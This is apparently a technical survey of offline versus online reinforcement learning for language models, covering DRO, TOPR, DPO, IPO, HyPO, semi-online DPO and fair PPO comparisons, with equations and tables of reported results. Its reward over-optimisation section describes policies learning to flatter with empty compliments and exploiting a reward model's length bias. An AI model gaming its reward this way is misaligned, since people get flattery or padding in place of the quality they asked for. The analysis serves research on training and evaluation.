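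ILQL adjusts the output of the model fitted to the data instead of training a new policy. During generation, it multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change, and then rescales the probabilities. An additional loss keeps $Q$ from overrating tokens absent from the data. The drawback is that a value network has to run alongside the language model at every step of generation. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, cite instability at this stage as a reason for training the policy directly.

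### Direct Reward Optimisation

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. For that policy, the log ratio of every completion satisfies

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\tau\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big]$$

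REBEL and CoPG remove the unknown $V^*(x)$ by subtracting one completion from another. With a single completion per prompt that is impossible, so DRO trains a second network to predict it and minimises the squared error

$$\tfrac12\Big(r(x,y)-V_\varphi(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

over both networks. The minimum is the optimal policy, under the same condition on the data as for CoPG.

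In the toy case used for CoPG, with $\tau=1$, $V^*$ is 1.82 and the optimum again gives A a probability of 0.81. The average score, 1, would be the natural baseline for a policy gradient, but it would be wrong here because it would require A to have a probability of 1.85. Since no policy can satisfy that, training would produce a biased compromise.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and scored answers, using T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. A PaLM 2 model judged the results. DRO beat the starting models in 78.9% and 81.5% of comparisons. Against Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, it won 63.4% with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger. The researchers tried three penalty strengths for KTO, but they gave it less information than DRO. DRO used the scores themselves,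 while KTO used good or bad labels based on whether each score was above the batch average. The gap might be smaller on data that consist of actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The test also left out A-LoL and weighted behaviour cloning. In a shorter run with the smaller model, giving the policy and the value estimate separate networks raised the win rate over the starting model from 55.5% to 76.6%, so DRO also benefits from a second network, which takes more memory.

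DRO treats the completion as one action. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) argues that this merges the scores for individual reasoning steps into a single total, so the learner can't tell which step earned which score. The paper proposes an offline method that treats each token as an action.

### What discarding bad completions loses

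A-LoL can discard a third of HH without much harm, but applying the same filter to a model that solves 5% of a set of hard problems would remove 95% of its attempts, along with any information they contain about its mistakes.

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether incorrect solutions are useful for training. They sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on this fixed set for one pass. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than their method, which also uses the incorrect ones. Most of the difference came from test problems that the model had previously solved rarely or never.

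Using the incorrect ones naively, with a reward of −1 and no correction, raised accuracy at first and then ruined the model. By the end, most of its output no longer contained a readable answer. The cause lies in what the update maximises on stored data:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}}\mu(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\sum_{y\ \text{bad}}\mu(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first sum has a maximum, but the second can grow without limit because a log-probability has no lower bound. On-policy training limits this growth because the policy stops sampling a completion that has become unlikely. When such a completion is stored, every pass over the data lowers its probability again, and the lost probability goes to texts about which the data may contain no information.

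*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which gradients grow in inverse proportion to the falling probability. This overstates the growth at the output layer, where the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the token's probability. That derivative rises only from 0.5 to just under 1 as the probability falls from 0.5 to almost 0. However, the gradient never shrinks as the probability falls, and this is enough to cause the damage.

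A badly chosen baseline can also cause it, as noted for CoPG. Le Roux and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline $c$ adds $-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the loss. This term has no gradient while the policy equals $\mu$, but once the two differ, a positive baseline pushes the policy further from $\mu$.

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every batch of an online run with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then returned to the same starting model and repeated the same updates on the same completions with the same rewards. The second run would be identical to the first in exact arithmetic, but the baseline term amplified tiny numerical differences, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero by step 100. With capped importance weights for each token, the replay kept up with the original run until about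 step 600 and then dropped sharply.

### Ways of damping the push

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), by Le Roux and colleagues, weights the likelihood update for a good completion by its reward. For a bad completion, it also multiplies the reward by $\min(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x),\,1)$, which shrinks to zero as the completion becomes unlikely under $\pi_\theta$. The researchers prove that the objective then has an upper bound, and that any positive floor under the weight of bad completions removes the bound. A-LoL's clipping has such a floor, at $1-\epsilon$, so Baheti and colleagues were testing bad completions without adequate damping when they found that removing negative advantages improved results.

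The table shows the weight on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ during training for a bad 200-token completion with a reward of −1, ignoring any division by length. For DRO, the value is 0 and $\tau$ is 1.

| Method | At the start | Each token 1% less likely | Each token 5% less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A-LoL as published | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-LoL's weight with $\epsilon=0.9$, if it kept the item | −1 | −0.13 | −0.1 |
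| TOPR | −1 | −0.13 | −0.00004 |
| Average token probability as weight, starting at 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| DRO | −1 | +1.0 | +9.3 |

DRO's gradient changes sign because its squared loss sets a finite target, so DRO raises the completion's probability again once the policy overshoots. TOPR only stops pushing the probability down, and for long texts it may stop too early. If each of 2,000 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the completion's weight falls to about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the experiments only went up to 512 tokens.

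The fifth row is the objective that Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, used for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

$$\sum_i R_i\,\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens, so that the second factor is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Because it maximises a probability and not its logarithm, the objective has an upper bound. They sampled eight answers per question from the fine-tuned starting model and kept 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect ones, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no importance weights. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024, but only from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025, which is less than half a problem out of 30. Answers on the 2025 set also became 53% longer. The damping in this method is weak, so the small learning rate and the brief training, about three and a half passes over the data, probably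 contributed to its stability. Lu and colleagues claim better stability than GRPO, but they compare their model with other published models and not with a GRPO run from the same starting point.

The balance between good and bad completions also matters. TOPR was most accurate when correct solutions carried about 10–20% of the total weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the dataset. A trainer can set this share by changing the baseline. If half the solutions are correct, a baseline of 0.7 turns the rewards of 1 and −1 into 0.3 and −1.7, which gives correct solutions 15% of the weight. The standard baseline, the average reward, would be 0 and leave their share at 50%. Selecting which completions to train on works slightly better than shifting the baseline. Over several rounds of sampling and training, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with incorrect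 ones raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection. On MATH, where the model had few correct solutions at first, this helped less in the early rounds.

### Stored human code

The starting model had written the data in those experiments, whereas Anand and colleagues used 8,321 Python submissions written by people for 609 problems. Rewards ranged from 1 for passing all tests to −1 for code that did not compile. They trained six base models using RLOO's advantages, normalised within groups of four, without importance weights. They argue that the data are effectively on-policy because language models already learn from human text.

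On MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, accuracy rose by 48% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 15% for one with 7 billion. Training the smaller model for ten passes over the data took 35 minutes on one GPU. But its accuracy peaked after four passes and fell to zero by the seventh, and every model family showed a similar collapse. Even if the data had been on-policy at first, they would soon have become off-policy as the model changed during training.

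The best warning sign was the variance of the log-probabilities the model gave the stored tokens. It stayed below 0.12 at the lowest learning rates and ended above 3,000 in two runs that collapsed. But it also rose in the runs that improved, and the model learned little in runs where it stayed flat, so no single threshold is safe. Checking accuracy on held-out problems after every pass is a more direct way to decide when to stop.

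### Stale data that the trainer can refresh

Some trainers sample new completions only rarely, which puts them between offline and ordinary training. With standard settings, performance suffers if sampling is too rare. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of completions, and average accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 for every algorithm it tested.

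In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made as many as 1,024 updates per batch. With PPO's usual clipping range, more and more tokens reached the limits and learning levelled off. With a range from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, tokens in incorrect answers had become far less likely under the trained model than under the model that generated them.

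Removing the tokens that had become extremely unlikely from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that followed them did. Once a token's probability has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the rest of the completion continues a text that the policy would almost never write. The later tokens can still have ordinary individual ratios, so a token-level method keeps training on them at full strength. A weight over the whole completion, like TOPR's, would have shrunk to almost zero.

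Tian and colleagues apply this idea more coarsely, dropping an entire incorrect answer once any of its tokens falls below the threshold. With this rule, they used four rounds of sampling instead of the usual 1,024. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO for four of five models, and training was on average 1.5 times as fast.

### When the scores are unnecessary

Sheng and colleagues used their archive much more simply, training the starting model to maximise the likelihood of the saved completions. They made one update per batch in the original order, without using the rewards or separating right answers from wrong ones. Across four benchmarks, the resulting model stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the online run on average. On a set of logic puzzles, training repeatedly on only the last batch, 0.1% of the archive, cut the gap to the final model from 71.9 points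 to 0.9. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to recover most of its performance on GSM8K.

Likelihood training makes a model more like the source of its data. Replaying the batches from the online run in reverse raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, but accuracy then fell back to 57% as the completions got older and worse. The rewards had already improved the source of the text during the online run. Scores are necessary when the stored completions come from a source no better than the starting model, because imitation then brings no improvement unless something separates the good completions from the bad. When the source is better, as it was for HH, where a 52-billion-parameter model had written the responses, imitation alone can account for much of the improvement. Any test of A-LoL, DRO or TOPR on new data should therefore include likelihood training on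 the same completions without scores.

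## Learning from stored preference pairs, and when fresh samples are needed

DPO had the highest average score in the HH comparison with A-LoL and other offline methods, although it learns from stored pairs without using any scores.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual KL-penalised objective. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises it is

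$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

As in REBEL, the obstacle is the normalising term $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. DPO avoids it by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that contains no reward model:

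$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]$$

As in CoPG, $\ell(y)$ is the log ratio of a completion's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss is the same as the reward model's loss, with $\beta\,\ell(y)$ in place of each score. The margin $m$ is the reward gap that the policy implies. For the toy completions A, B, C and D, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.25, a perfect fit reaches the same optimum as CoPG, where A has a probability of 0.81.

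### The same direction with a different weight

For one pair, a gradient step on the DPO loss moves the policy along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

P3O's pairwise policy gradient has the same bracket, but its weight is half the difference between the two penalised rewards. For example, A and C score 3 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$. Before training, both log ratios are 0, so the margin $m$ is 0, DPO's loss is 0.69 and its weight is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, while P3O's weight is 1.5. If A's log ratio later reaches 1 and C's falls to −4, the margin is 0.5, DPO's loss is 0.47 and its weight is 0.038, while P3O's weight is 1.25.

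If many people compare A with C, about 5% will prefer C, and their comparisons will push the other way. DPO's average weight is then $\beta\,(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(m))$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap, and P3O's is $\tfrac12(\Delta r-m)$. Both reach zero at $m=\Delta r$. For A and C, this happens when their log ratios differ by 30. Before that point, DPO gives less extra weight to large gaps than P3O does. At the start of training, P3O pushes A and C apart three times as hard as it pushes B and C apart, while for DPO the ratio is only about two.

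More importantly, P3O's derivation requires completions that the policy has just generated, whereas DPO accepts pairs from any source. The two methods can therefore match on every pair and still move the policy in different directions over a whole dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the factor $\sigma(-m)$. This fits Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, where a constant push against stored bad completions did damage.

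### When nobody disagrees

DPO's margin has a finite target only if some labellers disagree. Many datasets record a single judgement per pair, so the observed preference is 100% and the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows. Changing $\beta$ alters how fast the policy moves but doesn't give the margin a finite target. In practice, conflicting labels on similar pairs and a limited number of training steps limit the margin.

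Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives it as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)-\frac1{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the target difference between the log ratios is 5, and the update reverses if the policy exceeds it. If a share $p$ of labellers prefer the first completion, the average target becomes $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$.

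| Share preferring the first completion | DPO's target for the log-ratio difference, $\beta=0.1$ | IPO's target, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 30 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | None (infinite) | 5 |

Under IPO, a near-certain preference therefore moves the policy only slightly further than a strong one. However, every pair with a single label gets the same target, whether the preferred completion won clearly or by chance. A fixed margin may also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the rejected completion is more than $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, it remains more likely under a policy with zero IPO loss.

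### Text that the pairs do not contain

Both losses depend only on completions in the dataset. Suppose a reference model writes two answers about half the time each, people like them equally, and a third answer, which nobody has judged, has a reference probability of one in a million. If training moves the policy to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the log ratios of the first two answers both fall to −0.22. Their difference is still zero, so the DPO loss is still at its minimum even though the policy now produces the unjudged answer one time in five.

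*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-answer case like this to prove that DPO can fail even if it learns the rewards of the stored texts almost perfectly. With $\beta=0.1$, the shift above changes the implied rewards of the first two answers by only 0.02. If the reference model gives the third answer exactly zero probability, the policy's KL divergence is infinite, and so is its loss on the objective DPO was derived from.

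They express the difference between offline and online training in terms of coverage. DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, meaning that for every possible policy the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stays below some constant $C$. Online RLHF needs such a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Its policy can stay within that limit because online RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and because trainers can bound the reward model's scores. In the example, an online learner would soon sample the third answer, score it and apply a large KL penalty.

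For real text, the guarantees are too loose to predict much. If a policy always writes the same 50-token answer, and the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, the ratio is about $10^{15}$, and the possible error grows in proportion to it. The online guarantee is also weak, since with rewards between −3 and 3 and $\beta=0.1$ it only limits the KL divergence to 60.

The theory motivated hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. To compute the penalty's gradient, HyPO multiplies the log ratio by the gradient of the log-probability, the correct form described earlier. Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries, with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the results.

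| Model | Method | Win rate, % | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The KL divergence fell sharply for both models. The gain in win rate is clear for the larger model and about two standard errors for the smaller one. HyPO's win rate was still below published PPO results on the same task. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain every benefit of online training. For example, they say a learned reward function may generalise better.

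### When preferred completions become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two completions' log ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred completion loses probability. In the earlier example, log ratios of 1 for A and −4 for C gave a margin of 0.5. Log ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin and the same loss, but make A about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

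This happens in real training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the stored preferred completions lost probability under both online and offline training, and more so offline.

A fall is not always a sign of failure, because the lost probability may go to something better. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that a model initially writes equally often. Suppose the answers score 1, 5.5 and 10, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the second answer lies halfway between the others in the features that the model uses, learning that it beats the first also teaches the model that the third beats the second. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes the third answer 99% of the time, and the preferred answer in the data falls from 33% to 1%. (The paper's printed rewards make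 the first answer the best; the example works with the two reward weights swapped, as here.)

They confirmed this in a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features. They took all the training pairs from the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online RL made the best answer more likely and the preferred answers in the data less likely. When they removed the shared features, so that nothing learned about one answer applied to another, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers regardless of their quality.

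A trainer cannot tell from the log-probabilities of stored completions whether the policy has extrapolated well or badly. To find out which completions gained probability, the trainer has to sample from the policy and judge the samples.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

To isolate the effect of sampling, Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and relabelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpful dialogues, harmless dialogues and general chats. Offline training used these pairs directly. For online training, a preference model with 770 million parameters learned from the same pairs and then labelled fresh completions from the policy, which was the same size. (The paper prints IPO's target as $\beta/2$, which would make a larger $\beta$ weaken the regularisation, contrary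 to its own description.)

At equal KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally had a higher win rate, and its best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful dialogues than for the other two datasets. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline but only one setting online. However, online training used more computation.

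They then tested whether online training wins because it covers more varied text, in which case its saved data should help an offline learner. Replaying the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, because the updates are the same. Shuffling them removed most of the advantage, except on the chat data, though light shuffling did no harm.

High-quality completions did not solve the problem either. The starting model barely improved when Tang and colleagues trained it on pairs sampled entirely from the final online policy, which wrote much better text. Pairs with at least one completion from the starting model worked better. A model apparently learns little from comparing two excellent texts if it would not write either one itself.

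The gap narrowed only slowly as models grew to 11 billion parameters. The type of loss mattered more. When the policy only imitated the winner of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most for losses that also lower the probability of rejected completions.

These results do not refute Song and colleagues' account, although Tang and colleagues describe them as evidence against data coverage. The shuffled dataset covers what the online policy generated during its run. A policy trained on the same pairs in another order changes differently during training and may start generating text that neither run sampled.

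### Why a reward model should help at all

Online training has a clear advantage in a game, where each new attempt reveals a true score. In RLHF, a reward model labels the new completions, and it was trained on the same stored pairs that offline training uses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) points out that using a reward model this way can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

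They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that some policy implies and training finds the exact optimum at each stage. In the toy case, both reach the policy that writes A 81% of the time, RLHF in two stages and DPO in one.

To test this in practice, they trained Pythia models on the TL;DR preferences. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same pairs and had only one extra layer. They used DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy generated 25 completions per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scored completions became a new pair. With the same settings and number of gradient steps, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO. It also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without new human labels.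 When they trained on smaller fractions of the preference data, the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points.

They considered several explanations.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO trained for too short a time | A second pass over the stored pairs | The gap remained |
| Redundant samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no further gain |
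| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Stored pairs only from the supervised model, labelled by GPT-4o | Another round of online DPO still improved the offline policy |
| Separate reward models judge better than policies do | Accuracy on held-out pairs, and choosing the best of $N$ samples | The separate reward model did better on both |

They also doubt that better regularisation explains the gap, partly because both versions used the same regulariser. That argument is weak because DPO regularises the policy only on the texts in its pairs, so the same formula controls the policy's own outputs online but not offline. HyPO is stronger evidence for their view because it adds the missing control and still does not match PPO.

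Reward models judge better, as the last row of the table shows, even though both networks began from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging a text can be simpler than writing one. A few features may be enough to recognise a good summary, while a policy has to make a good choice at every token. *From r to Q* showed that the rewards DPO implies for single tokens are advantages, so the policy also has to learn how each choice affects everything that could follow. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. A reward model can learn a simple rule, and online training then searches only among policies that satisfy it, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies.

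This explanation predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 point. In another, the preference labels came from ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. A reward model can judge by this measure only if it has learned that summary, and a policy that had learned it could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

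Neither test rules out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, which also makes coverage easy. For ROUGE-L, the reward model is not given the human-written summary it would need, so it may have been poor, and online training against a poor reward model should fail under any of the explanations. The results fit Swamy and colleagues' explanation better than the alternatives, but they also fit a more modest claim, that online training helps when a reward model can learn something from the pairs that offline DPO misses.

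Tang and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, although they seem at first to contradict it. Among their offline policies, better accuracy on the stored pairs did not go with better writing, and their online policies classified those pairs no better than chance. Those figures measure how well the policies themselves classify pairs. The preference model that guided online training was more accurate than any of the policies, although it became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data. A more accurate preference model can therefore improve the policy's writing without making the policy better at classifying pairs.

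### Refreshing the pairs

A reward model, an answer checker or another language model that compares the texts can label the new pairs in online DPO. Wu and colleagues used a reward model in their comparison with P3O. If the reward model was trained on the stored pairs, Swamy and colleagues' puzzle fully applies. An outside language model or a checker adds judgements that the stored pairs do not contain, so an improvement is less surprising.

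Semi-online training copies the current weights to the model that generates text only once every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s=1$ and offline if the weights are never copied. At intermediate values of $s$, many machines can generate completions in parallel without waiting for each update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline pairs came from the model itself before training, and the same judge labelled the pairs in every version, so the comparison isolates the effect of refreshing the samples.

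The two tasks were mathematics with checkable answers and general chat. For chat, a learned reward model judged answers during training, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. The table gives accuracy for mathematics and, for the two chat benchmarks, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval and the score on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
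|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's column headings for the chat results appear to be out of order. The assignment here follows its later table, which repeats the rows for the untrained model and online DPO.)

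On MATH-500, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement, and refreshing the model that generates the pairs every 100 updates achieved all of it. For chat, offline DPO gained far less than online DPO on AlpacaEval. Refreshing every 10 updates nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but fell 7 points short on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 too unstable for chat. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so 32 updates covered the whole set, and 100 updates meant about three passes over pairs from the same old model. The instability may have come from reusing the same pairs rather than from the number of updates.

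Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally in mathematics, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks. GRPO learns from all the completions in a group and DPO from only two, but pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one did not noticeably improve DPO. In the mathematics runs, the probability of the preferred answers fell only slightly, and adding a likelihood loss to counter this did not help.

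Fresh samples also cause problems. In mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model collapsed to very short answers, so Lanchantin and colleagues recommend updating the reference model along with the generating model. The implied KL penalty then limits only how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, not from the original model. On chat, the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, and the researchers had to select checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

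The study used a single 8-billion-parameter model, and its error estimates for mathematics account for variation between samples from a trained model but not between training runs. Differences of a point or two between the online methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The comparison also does not show how a well-tuned PPO would do against DPO.

### When stored pairs are enough

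Stored pairs work best when the completions come from the model about to be trained and training lasts for a single, short round. In Swamy and colleagues' test with pairs from the supervised model, offline DPO did about as well as a round of online DPO from the same starting point. Fresh samples gave an advantage in the next round, after the policy had changed. A team that can afford only one round of human labels should therefore label its own model's completions rather than rely on an old public dataset.

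Pairs from a much stronger model are a poor substitute, judging by Tang and colleagues' failed attempt to train on them. If only such pairs are available, a sensible first step before DPO is likelihood training on the preferred completions, because it brings the policy closer to the text being compared.

Offline training is also reasonable when outputs are very short, or when the available judge is too unreliable to label new text. A trainer can still sample from the policy without labelling the samples, to measure its KL divergence or add HyPO's penalty. For long answers, or when the policy has to change a lot, stored pairs are a starting point. If a reliable judge is available, the Llama results favour refreshing the pairs every 5 to 10 updates for chat, and suggest that every 100 updates can be enough for mathematics with a large set of problems.

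## Testing an adapted optimiser against a fair PPO baseline

PPO lost badly in several of the comparisons described so far. It may be poorly suited to language models, or it may have been poorly tuned. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test that changes only the optimiser and measures more than the reward.

### What to hold fixed

Both methods should start from the same supervised model and use the same reward model, prompts and number of sampled completions. A budget of 512 completions can cover one answer to each of 512 prompts, which suits PPO, or four answers to each of 128, which suits RLOO. The fairest comparison lets each method divide the budget as suits it, as Wu and colleagues did when they gave PPO twice as many prompts as P3O.

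The results should report computation separately, because methods trained on the same data can need very different amounts of it. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave PPO and DPO the same labelled pairs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Training a 13-billion-parameter model took about three days with PPO, plus ten hours for the reward model, and nine hours with DPO. A team with PPO's budget could have run DPO about nine times, or run it once and spent the savings on new labelled pairs.

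Tuning is harder to equalise. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the HH dialogues with several strengths of KL penalty. The scores below come from a reward model that was not used in training. The starting model scored 0.532.

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
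| DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |

Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 halves PPO's improvement and removes most of its lead, while DPO's results barely change. A comparison with default settings therefore tends to favour DPO. Each method should get the same number of trial runs, and those runs should cover the settings that matter for it. For PPO, these include $\lambda$ and the critic's learning rate. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should continue past that edge.

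### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model scores some texts too highly, and a policy trained to maximise its score will learn to produce them. Suppose the toy example has a fifth completion, an empty compliment that the reference model writes once in a thousand answers. The reward model gives it 6, although people would give it −2. The reference model splits the remaining probability equally among the other four completions, which the reward model scores correctly. The table gives the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for three values of $\beta$.

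| Policy | KL divergence | Average reward-model score | Average true score | Share of compliments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Optimum at $\beta=2$ | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 6% |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.5$ | 4.1 | 4.8 | −0.1 | 61% |

Every row is a perfect solution, so the problem here does not come from the optimiser. At $\beta=0.5$, a weaker optimiser that got only part of the way to the solution might produce better text. The final reward is therefore a poor basis for ranking optimisers. It is better to save checkpoints throughout each run and plot both the training reward and an independent measure of quality against KL divergence. Matching $\beta$ is not enough for a fair comparison, because two methods with the same $\beta$ can stop at quite different distances from the reference model.

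Length can distort such a plot, because the KL divergence of a completion adds up over its tokens. At 0.2 per token, a 16-token answer has a divergence of 3.2 and a 60-token answer has a divergence of 12. A policy that has collapsed to very short answers can have a low divergence for that reason alone, so every point should be labelled with the average length.

When Ivison and colleagues trained for three passes over the prompts instead of one, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but accuracy at following exact instructions (IFEval) peaked halfway through the first pass and accuracy in grade-school mathematics peaked at the end of it. Lowering the KL penalty had a similar effect. The AlpacaEval 2 result was best at the lowest $\beta$, but mathematics accuracy dropped sharply. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and had also labelled the preference data, so it favoured the same kinds of response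 as the reward model and was not an independent judge.

Overall performance fell steeply as $\beta$ shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters, but held up better when it had 70 billion. The larger model was also much better at selecting answers. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model raised the benchmark average by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But the policies that PPO trained with the two models had nearly the same averages, 62.8 and 62.2. Results with one reward model may not carry over to another, so the evidence for an optimiser is stronger if it beats the baseline with two.

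### Noise in judges and in training runs

With 200 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 5 points. If a judge compares each method with a common baseline, it takes about 800 prompts to show that one method beats another by 5 points at two standard errors. Comparing the two methods' answers directly takes about 400.

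Using more prompts doesn't show how much a result depends on luck in training. That requires repeated runs with different random seeds. Ivison and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and the 70-billion-parameter reward model on two sets of prompts. One run averaged 65.8 across the benchmarks, while the other averaged 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3, and scored 20 points lower than the first in reasoning. With only one run per setting, we can't tell whether the second set of prompts was worse or the run went wrong by chance.

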